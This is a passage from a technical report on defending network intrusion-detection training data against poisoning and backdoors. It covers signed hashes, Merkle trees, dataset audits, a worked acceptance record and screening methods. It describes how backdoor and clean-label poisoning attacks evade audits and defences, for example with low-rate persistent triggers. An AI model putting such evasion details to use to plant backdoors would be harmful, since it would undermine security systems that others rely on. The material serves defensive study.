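Once the sensor closes a capture file, it should hash the contents, commonly with SHA-256, and sign the hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Hashing can only reveal later changes, so the sensor should do it before anyone cleans the data. Korkmaz and colleagues, for instance, removed duplicates from their capture by deleting near-identical packets recorded within 5 milliseconds of each other. An operator who does the same should keep the signed original and sign the cleaned version separately.

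One hash for a whole file has two drawbacks. Checking a single record requires the entire file, and a mismatch does not reveal which record changed. A Merkle tree solves both problems by combining many hashes into one. With eight records, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each record, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and compute a hash of each pair, which gives four.
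3. Repeat this to get two hashes and then one, called the root.
4. Sign the root.

To check that record 3 belongs to the signed set, an auditor needs the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, then combines the result with the three hashes one at a time, in that order. If the final hash matches the signed root, record 3 was in the set.

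Eight records need three hashes because 8 is 2³, and each doubling of the set adds one more. Sixteen million is just under 2²⁴, so the proof for a set of that many records needs about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Building the tree takes about 32 million hash computations, probably a minute or so on an ordinary computer. If the operator keeps the intermediate hashes, it can also find an altered record by following the mismatches down from the root.

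*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies this method to about 9,600 vehicle sound recordings. Each record's hash covers its identifier, label, original recording and computed features, so changing a label also changes the root. Before training, a program recomputes the root and stops if it does not match. For training traffic, the equivalent record would combine a flow's features and label with the hash of the capture file they came from.

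The paper also demonstrates the kind of attack that this would stop. Changing 48 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, made the classifier mistake about 96% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The dataset contained so few trucks that the 48 labels were about a quarter of the truck examples used for training. Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic measures of this type are the only reliable defences is too strong, because the paper assumes an attacker who edits unsigned files. If a dishonest labeller submits false labels before the operator builds the tree, the tree will preserve them.

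A signature does not prove when the signer made it, because they can set their clock back. To prove that the data existed by a certain date, the operator can send the root to an outside timestamping service or publish it in a log that allows additions but no changes. Somebody could still submit an old recording as new, so neither method proves that the sensor captured the traffic on that date.

Dahme signs the root with ML-DSA, a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Archived signatures should use such standards because anyone who later breaks an older method could forge records for old data. Another reason is that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, affect some of the cryptography now in use but, according to the companies, not the newer US post-quantum standards.

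Hashes and signatures take little computing time. Most of the effort goes into protecting the private key, keeping the signed originals and making sure that somebody verifies them before each training run. Merkle trees are routine in some fields, such as the public logs of website certificates, but there is little evidence that operators use them for training traffic.

### Five cases

The table gives the results for five kinds of bad data when an operator applies all of these checks and verifies the signed root before training. "Passes" means the check finds nothing wrong.

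| Case | Device certificate | Attestation | MUD profile | Independent capture | Signed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a capture file in storage | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Catches it |
| A device forges another's source address | Passes, unless the network ties it to each packet | Passes | May catch it | Catches it if the sensor records the port | Passes |
| Someone swaps an outside dataset for a doctored copy | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Catches it if the operator has the publisher's real key |
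| An attacker compromises a device with a valid certificate | Passes | May catch it | May catch it | Passes | Passes |
| The device's owner is the attacker | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If the signing key is on the same server as the capture files, an intruder can edit a file and sign the new version. Keeping the key inside the sensor is safer. Even if the intruder stole the key, a root already published in a log would expose the change.

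An attacker who swaps the dataset can sign the doctored copy with their own key, and the signature will be valid even though it isn't the publisher's. The operator therefore has to get the publisher's key, or the correct root, from somewhere other than the download page.

A compromised device with a valid certificate passes most of the checks. Korkmaz and colleagues point out that commercial products that look for unusual logins miss such a device, because it logs in exactly as it did before. Attestation may detect altered software, subject to the gaps already described, and the MUD profile may catch connections to new destinations.

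Korkmaz and colleagues instead used an anomaly detector to watch the traffic. It detected all 24 of their simulated attacks on a single test device. After an alert, their system disconnected the device in about a third of a second and revoked its certificate about a tenth of a second later. But they trained the detector on traffic they knew was harmless because they had generated it themselves. An operator who is still deciding whether to train on a device's traffic doesn't yet know that it is harmless. Revoking the certificate also doesn't remove rows the device has already contributed, so the operator should probably set aside everything captured since the last successful attestation.

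### Authentic traffic from a dishonest owner

The hardest case is an attacker who owns the device. The attacker buys a genuine camera, leaves its software unchanged and uses it only to contact permitted servers, but can still influence its traffic, for example by changing its settings or by controlling what it films and when. The certificate is real, the software matches the reference values, the sensor records exactly what the camera sent and nobody edits the file. Every check therefore gives the correct result, even though the training traffic contains what the attacker wanted.

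An owner who replaced the camera's software might fail attestation, but the attack doesn't require replacing it. The checks establish facts about a device, its software and a recording. They don't measure the intentions of whoever controlled the device, so they can't establish whether the source was honest. Birkholz and colleagues draw a related distinction between trustworthiness, a quality of a system, and trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation can inform that choice, but the operator still has to make it.

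The document suggests a partial remedy. A manufacturer's endorsement may be enough to identify a healthy laptop, but a company may want to admit only the laptops it legally owns. An operator could likewise train only on devices in its own inventory. This would work reasonably well for an office, but a vendor that relies on customer telemetry can't do it because nearly all of its sources belong to other people.

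Ownership doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer either. The manufacturer issues the original certificate, usually supplies the reference values for attestation, and writes the MUD file. If an attacker controls the manufacturer, three of the five checks rely on information from the attacker. An operator should count these three checks as one piece of evidence about the manufacturer.

### PCAP-Backdoor and live traffic

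PCAP-Backdoor, by Chathoth and Lee, demonstrates an attack that inserts extra packets into capture files, which shows why it matters where traffic is captured. A signature would not reveal the change if the attacker signed the file after inserting the packets. Comparing the file with an independent sensor's recording would expose the inserted packets, because they never crossed the network and so would not appear in the recording.

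Checking the finished file against the MUD profile might also help. In the experiments, the inserted packets went to a fixed destination that the attacker chose, and the check would flag that destination if the profile did not allow it. But an attacker who had read the profile would presumably choose a destination it allowed.

Independent capture would not stop the same attack if the device actually sent the extra packets, because the sensor would record them correctly and the operator would sign a genuine recording of poisoned traffic. This is an inference, since Chathoth and Lee edited recordings and did not test sending the packets live.

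Sending the extra packets on a live network would be harder. The researchers' program could look ahead in a recording to find the reply to each packet, or the gap before the next one, and fit the extra packets around them. A device can't do this with live traffic because the later packets haven't arrived yet. The program also wrote both sides of some exchanges, but on a real network another machine has to send the replies.

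Timing is also less predictable. In one example from the paper, the inserted packets are only 2 milliseconds apart, and delays on a busy Wi-Fi network can easily vary by more than that. This could matter because the backdoor for Mirai traffic worked better when the researchers shortened the delay between packets. Firewalls may block some of the packets, and a detector already in service may flag them and keep them out of the next training set. At a 2% poisoning rate, the altered flows could also be a sizeable share of one device's traffic, which an analyst might notice.

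None of this looks too hard for an attacker who can run programs on the device. The extra packets use ordinary protocols, and the detector's features are mostly running statistics, which should tolerate some variation in timing. Using the finished backdoor also requires sending the trigger live, so the attacker needs that ability anyway.

A moderately skilled attacker therefore seems able to send the altered traffic live, though the attack would probably succeed less often than it did when Chathoth and Lee tested it on edited files. Someone who can only change a device's settings would find this much harder. Researchers could test the live attack by having one device on an isolated network send the altered traffic, recording it with an independent sensor, and training a detector on the recording.

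## Accepting a traffic dataset from a third party

An operator has to judge a third party's traffic dataset from its files, the publisher's documentation and anything other users have found out. The recorded events are already over, so the operator can't inspect the cameras or choose where to put the sensor, as it can on its own network.

### The datasets in common use

Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, compared 89 public datasets. Five of the best known are:

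| Dataset | Publisher | Origin of the traffic | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity | Simulated users and attacks on a small test network, over five days in July 2017 | Addresses of attackers and victims, and times of the attacks |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | The same institute, with Canada's Communications Security Establishment | A larger test network in 2018 | Addresses and times |
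| UNSW-NB15 | University of New South Wales | A commercial traffic generator and a test network, over 31 hours in 2015 | The generator's own attack categories |
| CTU-13 | Czech Technical University | Real malware on controlled machines in 2011, alongside real university traffic | The infected machines, with detailed labels for their connections |
| Kitsune | Researchers at Ben-Gurion University | Nine attacks on a small IoT network in 2017 and 2018 | Each packet marked as attack or benign |

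In CIC-IDS2017, software agents imitated 25 people's normal use of the network. For its much bigger successor, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018* lists 50 attacking machines and a victim organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers. UNSW-NB15's publishers computed its 49 features with the network monitors Argus and Bro (now Zeek), according to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024).

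CTU-13 is the only one of the five with real background traffic, which may include undetected attacks.

In their survey, Goldschmidt and Chudá recorded 13 properties of each dataset, but none of them covers hashes, signatures or version histories. An operator has to check each download page to see whether the publisher supplies these. Goldschmidt and Chudá also measured the size and duration of each dataset themselves because the published descriptions sometimes didn't match the files, which is a reason for caution about documentation.

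A dataset's name is not enough to identify it. At least seven versions of CIC-IDS2017 exist, most of them corrections by other research groups. The original has 3.1 million flows by one survey's count, while two corrected versions have 2.1 million and 1.8 million. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 grew from 16.2 million flows to 63.2 million. Publishers also revise their own datasets. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) describes a dataset that its publishers reissued with two more capture files, a new labelling scheme and one class of attack missing.

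### What the audits found

CIC-IDS2017 shows how much can go wrong even when the attacks are simulated. In 2021, about four years after the capture, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen compared the dataset's flow records with the original packets and read the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the records (*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*).

They found that CICFlowMeter cut connections in the wrong place. TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, closes a connection after each side has sent a packet with a FIN flag, which means that side has no more data to send. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets, usually just two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

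The labels had a different problem. The publishers marked every flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack as malicious, but many of these connections had failed or carried no data from the attacker. For example, the botnet's controller rejected about two-thirds of the infected machines' attempts to contact it. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows, gave the empty connections a separate "attempted" label, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the data before and after these changes. For the test, they counted attempted attacks as benign.

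| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| All classes, weighted by size | About 2.8 million | About 2.3 million | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The cross-site scripting result means little, because the test used only about seven flows, a quarter of the 27 available. The bottom row is more important, because the overall score did not change after the team rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data. Anyone who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect the dataset.

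The classifier also achieved its original botnet score for the wrong reason. It had learned to look for RST packets, which abort a connection, so it was recognising failed connections rather than botnet traffic. The rule it learned from the dataset was much like a backdoor, except that nobody had planned it.

The audit itself seems to contain an error. Its results table lists 447,362 attempted attacks, but the attack classes in the same table shrink by only about 9,100 flows at that stage. The number of benign flows fell by exactly 447,362 when the team repaired the cut connections, so that figure was probably entered in the wrong row.

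Later audits found errors that the 2021 one had missed. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reports many more in both of the institute's datasets, affecting the attacks, features, documentation and labels. Liu's team had to reverse-engineer the labelling rules because nobody had published them. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin and colleagues, 2022) reports duplicated and misordered packets and unlabelled attacks.

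Careful people can disagree widely about how many flows in a capture are malicious. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) lists the malicious flows for one day of the capture, a Thursday, as 2,216 in the original, 222 in the version by Engelen and colleagues, and 64,407 in the version by Lanvin and colleagues. Most of the increase in the Lanvin version probably comes from a port scan that the earlier versions had treated as benign.

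Pekar and Jozsa also found that about 2.6 million of the 56.4 million captured packets, or 4.6%, were duplicates. Random forests still scored well on all five versions of the dataset tested. Pekar and Jozsa take this partly as a sign that the method is robust, but they acknowledge that high scores can hide flaws in the data. That warning seems more useful to an operator, because each model was tested on data from the same version it was trained on, with the same faults.

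### Faults in the other datasets

*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined seven datasets, including four of the five above (all but Kitsune), and more than 65 classes of attack. It found questionable design in all seven datasets.

Protocol and time-to-live features alone are enough to separate malicious from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy. Time-to-live is a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, and its starting value depends on the operating system. The attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the others, so a detector could score well by identifying the operating system instead of the attack.

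In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, some of the password-guessing attacks targeted a closed port. *NetSentry* (2022) reported that two of the dataset's attack classes contained only SYN packets, which request a connection, and RST packets, which refuse it. Its researchers recorded 4,050 new flows to replace one of those classes. CTU-13 has better labels than the others, but one of its scenarios includes several hundred flows that never took place.

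Some datasets also contain far less variety than their size suggests. The corrected CIC-IDS2017 of Engelen and colleagues has 159,023 port-scan flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release, removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, and had 7,695 port-scan flows left. The starting versions may differ slightly, but the two counts for distributed denial of service, another large class, differ by only 21 flows.

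These faults have affected published results. Flood and colleagues retested CADE, a system for detecting kinds of attack absent from its training data, after removing the time of each flow from its features. On the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the F1 score for one attack fell from 0.9999 to 0.05. Each attack had taken place within a short period, so the time alone was nearly enough to identify it. On a corrected version of the data, CADE scored above 0.99 without the times for two of the three attacks and failed completely on the third. Flood and colleagues' conclusion that performance was poor in every setup except the original is therefore too harsh.

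### The chance of noticing deliberate changes

Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 research papers that used these datasets, most from leading security conferences. They found evidence that only three had audited the original packets. By March 2024, Google Scholar listed 3,264 citations of the work that introduced the institute's two datasets. Wide use is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined a dataset closely.

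An attacker's changes would be much smaller than the errors that went unnoticed in CIC-IDS2017. Roughly 730,000 of its original 2.8 million or so flows were meaningless fragments. Spelter and colleagues' backdoor worked reliably at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, which would be about 140 flows in a dataset of that size.

A security company might be more careful than the researchers, who had little reason to look for sabotage in a university's dataset. But the auditors found errors by looking for broken flows and false labels. A clean-label attack contains neither, so even a careful audit of this type could miss it.

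If the publisher supplies the packets, an operator can discard the finished flow records and compute its own from the packets. This would remove any edits to the records, such as those in the experiments by Spelter and colleagues, even if the operator had not detected them. Edits to the packets, such as those by Chathoth and Lee, would remain.

The packet captures behind a published dataset are often available. fkie-cad's *cic ids2017*, a catalogue page by a German research group, lists captures for each day of that dataset. Liu, Engelen and colleagues, in *CNS2022 Code*, tell users to download the packets, process them with a repaired version of CICFlowMeter and then run a labelling program. Merely comparing the new records with the published ones would be a poor test for tampering, because hundreds of thousands of differences caused by ordinary errors would hide 140 deliberate ones.

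Labels are harder to recreate, because the operator still depends on the publisher's account of who attacked whom and when. Engelen and colleagues found that even the attack times on the website of the dataset they studied were imprecise. Liu and colleagues recommend that publishers always release their labelling rules. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that publishers rarely release the programs and settings they used to produce features and labels.

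### Formats for documenting a dataset

Several general formats exist for recording where a dataset came from. Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, a list of questions that publishers answer in prose. The others can be read by software:

- Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and structure. Version 1.0 appeared in 2024.
- The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, released version 1.0 of its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. They cover a dataset's source, history and permitted uses.
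- SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. SPDX 3.0 (2024) added a profile for datasets. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning datasets since version 1.5 (2023), and version 1.7 followed in October 2025.

None of them was designed for network traffic, but an operator could fit most of the important facts into them.

| Format | Capture point | Device owner | Label method |
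|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Answer about collection | Answer about collection | Answer about labelling |
| Croissant 1.0 | Collection field in its "responsible AI" extension | No dedicated field | Annotation fields in the same extension |
| Data Provenance Standards 1.0 | Source and method fields | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| SPDX 3.0 | "Sensor" field | No dedicated field | Collection or preprocessing field |
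| CycloneDX | Custom properties | Custom properties | Custom properties |

The gap in the middle column is serious because a device's owner can poison its traffic without failing any technical check. Several of the formats have a place for the dataset's owner or originator, but that may be a university that recorded other people's devices. An operator should add a custom field for the number of devices each party controlled and those devices' share of the flows.

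The label field should state the labeling rule and where the labels are stored. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) found labels in flow records, file and directory names, and separate metadata, and found that some datasets had no labels.

Croissant has the best evidence of adoption for datasets. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two popular hosting sites, generate it automatically, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required it for new dataset papers in 2025. However, if somebody uploads a doctored copy of CIC-IDS2017, the site will automatically generate a well-formed description of that copy. SPDX and CycloneDX are well established for software, but that is weak evidence that people use them for datasets, let alone for traffic datasets.

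Provenance is also harder to record when a dataset is merged from several others. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that existing systems for certifying software can't represent products with several parents from different organisations. One merged dataset in the survey by Goldschmidt and Chudá combines traffic from three networks, recorded in 2015, 2017 and 2018. An operator would need a separate record for each parent dataset, because an error in any parent carries over into the merged version.

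### Data replaced behind an unchanged link

A dataset can change after people have started to rely on it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues studied image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses. Each user downloads the images separately and may receive different images from those the publisher saw. Some of the addresses belonged to domains whose registration had expired, so an attacker could buy those domains and replace the images without changing the publisher's list. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

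Traffic datasets usually come as a few large archives from one place, so an attacker can't buy a small piece in this way, but anyone who gains control of that place can replace everything. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, fkie-cad's *cse cic ids2018* gives a command that copies the current contents of an online storage folder, so two operators who run it a year apart could receive different data under the same name.

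A supplier can also change a dataset without malicious intent. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an outside supplier can alter its cleaning procedure or the meaning of a field without announcing a new version, and the user's system won't record the change unless someone has set it up to do so. A dataset's address can change too. The corrected data of Engelen and colleagues has had two addresses on their research group's website, so an operator who follows an old link in a paper has to decide whether it still leads to the right page.

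Hashes stop silent replacement if the operator takes the following steps:

1. Download the files and compute a hash of each one.
2. Compare the results with hashes that the publisher issued through a different channel, such as a signed release or the original paper.
3. Store the files and hashes where the training program can read them but not change them.
4. Recompute the hashes before every training run, and stop if any of them differs.

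If the publisher has issued no hashes, the operator can compare hashes with another organisation that downloaded the dataset earlier. Matching hashes would show that the files did not change between the two downloads, though both organisations might have received a version that somebody had already altered.

Carlini and colleagues recommend hashes for image datasets too, but websites often resize or recompress images, and these harmless changes alter the hash. A finished traffic archive should never change, so any mismatch should be explained. If the operator itself keeps updating a dataset, tools such as DVC and lakeFS can save a fixed snapshot for each training run.

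### Proving which data a model used

Some operators buy a trained detector instead of a dataset. The vendor may state which data it used, but the customer can't confirm this from a hash of the model. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a hash can't show that the stated procedure produced the file, because training the same model twice usually gives slightly different results.

Cryptography offers a possible solution. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for language models that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The trainer first publishes a root hash that commits it to a particular dataset. For each training step, it then proves that it chose records from that dataset and updated the model according to the declared rules. Finally, it combines these proofs into a single proof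 that anyone can check.

Checking a proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes takes under 0.2 seconds. Proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds, so a run of 10,000 steps would need roughly two to four days if the trainer proved them one after another. These figures are for fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of values in an existing model, and the proof does not cover the original training. They are a rough guide at best, because the paper is uneven, with a survey of earlier work that strays into Wi-Fi gesture recognition and emotion detection.

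Intrusion detectors are much smaller than language models, so proving how they were trained should take less computation. However, many of them use decision trees, and the system proves a type of calculation that trees don't perform. For a small detector, it would often be simpler for the vendor to give the dataset and training program to an independent auditor, who would repeat the training. The auditor would have to accept small differences between the retrained model and the vendor's, and a backdoor might be small enough to fall within the accepted range.

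Even a perfect proof would establish only that the model came from the stated data. If the dataset contained 140 poisoned flows when the vendor published the root hash, the proof would confirm that the vendor had used them. A proof would also be valid under the federated attack by Nguyen and colleagues, in which every gateway follows the training procedure but trains on poisoned traffic. These proofs are useful against a vendor that lies about its data, but an operator that trains its own detector has little need for them.

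### A worked acceptance record

Suppose a logistics company wants more examples of attacks on warehouse devices, and a university laboratory has published a dataset called Quayside-IoT (a name invented for this example). The dataset contains 4.2 million flows from 40 devices, and 90,000 of the flows are malicious. The company fills in the following record before anybody trains on the data.

| Field | Entry | Result |
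|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Quayside-IoT 1.1, downloaded December 1, 2026: 12 capture files and one file of flow records | Satisfactory |
| Publisher | University laboratory. Its staff confirmed their signing key by telephone, on a number from the university's directory | Satisfactory |
| Integrity | All 13 files match the signed hashes | Satisfactory |
| Change history | 300,000 more flows than version 1.0. The release notes mention only "minor fixes" | Unresolved |
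| Capture point | Mirror port on the warehouse's main switch | Satisfactory |
| Device owners | The laboratory owns 31 devices. Volunteers lent nine cameras, which supplied 14% of the flows | Exclude the cameras |
| Attack method | Six tools, run from two laboratory machines. In 2,400 of 8,000 password-guessing flows, the target never replied | Exclude the 2,400 flows |
| Label method | Addresses and times. The laboratory has not released its program, and the company's reconstruction disagrees on 54,600 flows | Unresolved |
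| Features | The company will ignore the published flow records and compute its own from the packets | Satisfactory |
| Outside audits | None | Noted |
| **Decision** | **Quarantine** | Review by January 15, 2027 |

Quarantine means the company keeps the files in storage that no training program can read. The company has found no sign of tampering in the record and no problem with the publisher's identity or hashes, so rejecting the dataset would be premature. But the unexplained flows make up 7% of the dataset, and the company can't yet tell whether the labels are right.

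The laboratory can describe how it recruited the volunteers, but it can't establish what they did with their cameras. The cameras supplied about 588,000 flows, or 65,000 each. At a poisoning rate of 0.005%, a backdoor would need 210 flows, about 0.3% of what one camera sent.

It is better for the company to keep the benign traffic from the 31 laboratory devices as well as the attacks. If it kept only the attacks and used benign traffic from its own warehouses, a detector could learn to tell the two networks apart instead of learning what an attack looks like, which is the fault in UNSW-NB15.

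The company will change its decision to "accept" if the laboratory accounts for the 300,000 new flows and releases its labelling program, and the program explains the disputed labels. The exclusions will still apply. If the laboratory has not replied by the review date, or any file no longer matches its hash, the company will reject version 1.1.

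## Screening traffic before training

The logistics company in the last example could confirm who published its dataset and verify that nobody had changed the files, but still train on poisoned flows. Screening looks for poison in the records and removes or alters suspicious ones before training. The operator doesn't know what the attacker's trigger looks like, so every screening method relies on an assumption about how poisoned records differ from clean ones, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

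### Voting by models trained on slices of time

In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed a way to remove unnoticed attacks from an anomaly detector's training traffic without using labels. They assume that any one attack occupies only a small part of a long recording. A worm outbreak, for example, usually fades once defenders patch or disconnect the infected machines. The method has four steps:

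1. Divide the recording into slices of about three hours and train a small anomaly detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
2. Let every micro-model judge each packet in a second recording. A vote of 1 means abnormal and 0 means normal.
3. Average the votes to get the packet's score.
4. Keep the packets whose score is no higher than a threshold, V, and train the final detector on them.

With N micro-models, the score is

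score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

where L is a model's vote and w is its weight. In simple voting all the weights are equal. In weighted voting, which did slightly better, a model's weight is the number of packets it trained on.

Suppose there are 100 equally weighted micro-models and V is 0.35. If an attack appeared in 10 slices, the 10 models trained on those slices learned to accept it, but the other 90 vote against it. Its score is 0.90, so the method removes it. An attack that appeared in 65 slices would get only 35 votes against it and would stay. In general, the method removes an attack only if the share of micro-models it has poisoned is below 1 − V.

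Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers. They used 300 hours for the micro-models, 100 for the final detector and 100 for testing. The two detectors, Anagram and Payl, look for unusual byte patterns in packet contents.

| Detector and server | Attacks caught, no screening | Attacks caught, with screening | False positives, no screening | False positives, with screening |
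|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without screening, Anagram detected no attacks because its training traffic contained the same attacks. Screening that traffic with Snort, which detects known attacks by their signatures, raised Anagram's detection rate to only 17–20%.

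These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers used the voting thresholds that gave the best detection, which an operator couldn't identify without labelled attacks. Each test contained fewer than 100 attack packets, from attacks on one type of forum software. Encryption now hides most of the packet contents that Anagram and Payl relied on, but the voting rule should work with any detector that marks records as normal or abnormal.

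Long-lasting attacks are the more serious weakness. When the researchers put one attack packet into every slice and into the second recording, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The earlier example of 10 million flows collected over 30 days would have 240 three-hour slices. An attacker with 100 poisoned flows could reach at most 42% of them, but one with only 500, a poisoning rate of 0.005%, could reach every slice. If a camera shows the same quirk from the first day to the last, the vote classifies it as normal traffic.

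Attackers who vary their code to avoid signatures do worse. Cretu and colleagues added 20 differently disguised samples of one attack to each of the 100 slices, and the vote still removed all 100 new samples from the second recording, because a micro-model trained on some disguises still flagged the others as abnormal.

### Sharing models between sites

Cretu and colleagues let sites compare results to deal with an attack that fills one site's recording. Each site trains a second model on the packets its vote rejected and sends this model of abnormal traffic to the others. Exchanging models of normal traffic would not be useful, because normal traffic varies too much between sites. If site A's model has learned to accept an attack that appeared only briefly at site B, B will have rejected it, and A can find it in B's abnormal model.

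Site A can then correct its own model in two ways. The faster way is to delete every pattern that also appears in a partner's abnormal model. This took less than half a minute and restored detection to 100% on all three servers, but the false positive rate rose by a factor of about two or more (from 0.10% to 0.24% on one server) because some patterns that were abnormal at one site were legitimate at another. The slower way is to check A's training packets against the partners' models, drop those that match and retrain. This took 11 to 33 minutes and also restored detection to 100%, without increasing false positives.

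The comparison catches a persistent attack at one site only if some partner has seen a smaller amount of the same attack, which was always the case in the experiment. If an attacker invents a trigger for one company and uses it nowhere else, no partner's abnormal model will contain it. The comparison would also fail if a manufacturer shipped the same poisoned camera to every partner, because the trigger would look normal everywhere. A dishonest partner could also list a competitor's legitimate traffic as abnormal, a risk that Cretu and colleagues acknowledge but do not solve.

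### Looking inside a neural network

The labels in a classifier's training data allow a different kind of screening. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give a poisoned record and an honest record the same label for different reasons. In one example, an attacker puts a sticker on stop signs and labels the photographs "speed limit". The network recognises real speed limit signs by their appearance, but classifies the poisoned photographs by the combination of a stop sign and a sticker.

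This difference shows up in the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. Activation clustering trains a network on the untrusted data, saves the activations of the last layer before the output for every training record, and compresses each set to about ten numbers. It then splits the records under each label into two clusters.

The split always produces two clusters, even in clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either of them is poisoned. One sign is their relative size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. Chen and colleagues had more success with a second test, in which they retrained the network without the suspicious cluster and then used it to classify the omitted records. If the network put most of them in another class, they had probably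 come from that class and been falsely labeled.

The method separated poisoned images of handwritten digits from clean ones almost perfectly when 10% of each class was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels was only 59% accurate. The method also worked on a varied class made by merging several digits.

Clean-label poisoning undermines the second test. If the office camera's 100 poisoned rows are benign, a network retrained without them should still classify them as benign, so the test would clear them. The size test is also doubtful for network traffic, because a small separate cluster could just as easily come from a legitimate device with unusual traffic.

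In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) use the same internal numbers differently. For each label, they subtract the average from every record's list of numbers and find the direction in which the records vary most. A record's outlier score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the records with the highest scores and retrains the model.

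The method assumes that the poisoned and honest groups have averages far enough apart to dominate the variation. Let d be the distance between the two averages, σ² a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε the poisoned share of the records under that label. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are almost completely separable if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof requires d to be about 11 times σ at a poisoned share of 5%, about 77 times σ at 0.1%, and about 346 times σ at 0.005%. The method may work at shorter distances, but the guarantee soon becomes useless as the poisoned share falls.

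The researchers tested the method on photographs, with 5,000 images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, and the method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst of the main results, it left 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The defender has to guess the maximum amount of poison, and the method removes one and a half times that amount from every class, including clean ones.

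Both papers assumed false labels and tested poisoning rates of at least 5% of a class, far above the rates that have worked against intrusion detectors.

### Why decision trees need something else

Many security products use decision trees, which have no hidden layers and therefore no activations to cluster. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, such as 9,000 bytes sent, until it reaches an answer. An operator could train a separate neural network just to screen the data, but that network might not learn the same backdoor as the trees.

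Applying the methods directly to the features works less well. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak in raw images, and *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) reports similar results for software. That study hid 6,000 poisoned files among roughly 300,000 unpoisoned benign ones and adapted three methods to the 32 most important features. The results below are for a tree-based classifier and one of the easier triggers to find.

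| Screening method | Poisoned files removed, out of 6,000 | Honest files removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 |
| Density clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 |

The isolation forest did very well with the top 32 features, but with all the features it found only about 1% of the poisoned samples. Using all the features seems to cause the same problem with network traffic. In their 2023 attack on botnet detectors, Severi and colleagues trained an isolation forest on a clean tenth of the data, using the full set of features, and its F1 score for finding poisoned rows never reached 0.02.

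### Clustering the benign traffic

A defence designed for security data takes up this lesson about features. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, make four assumptions about the attack:

- The poison is all in records labelled benign, because the attacker can't change labels.
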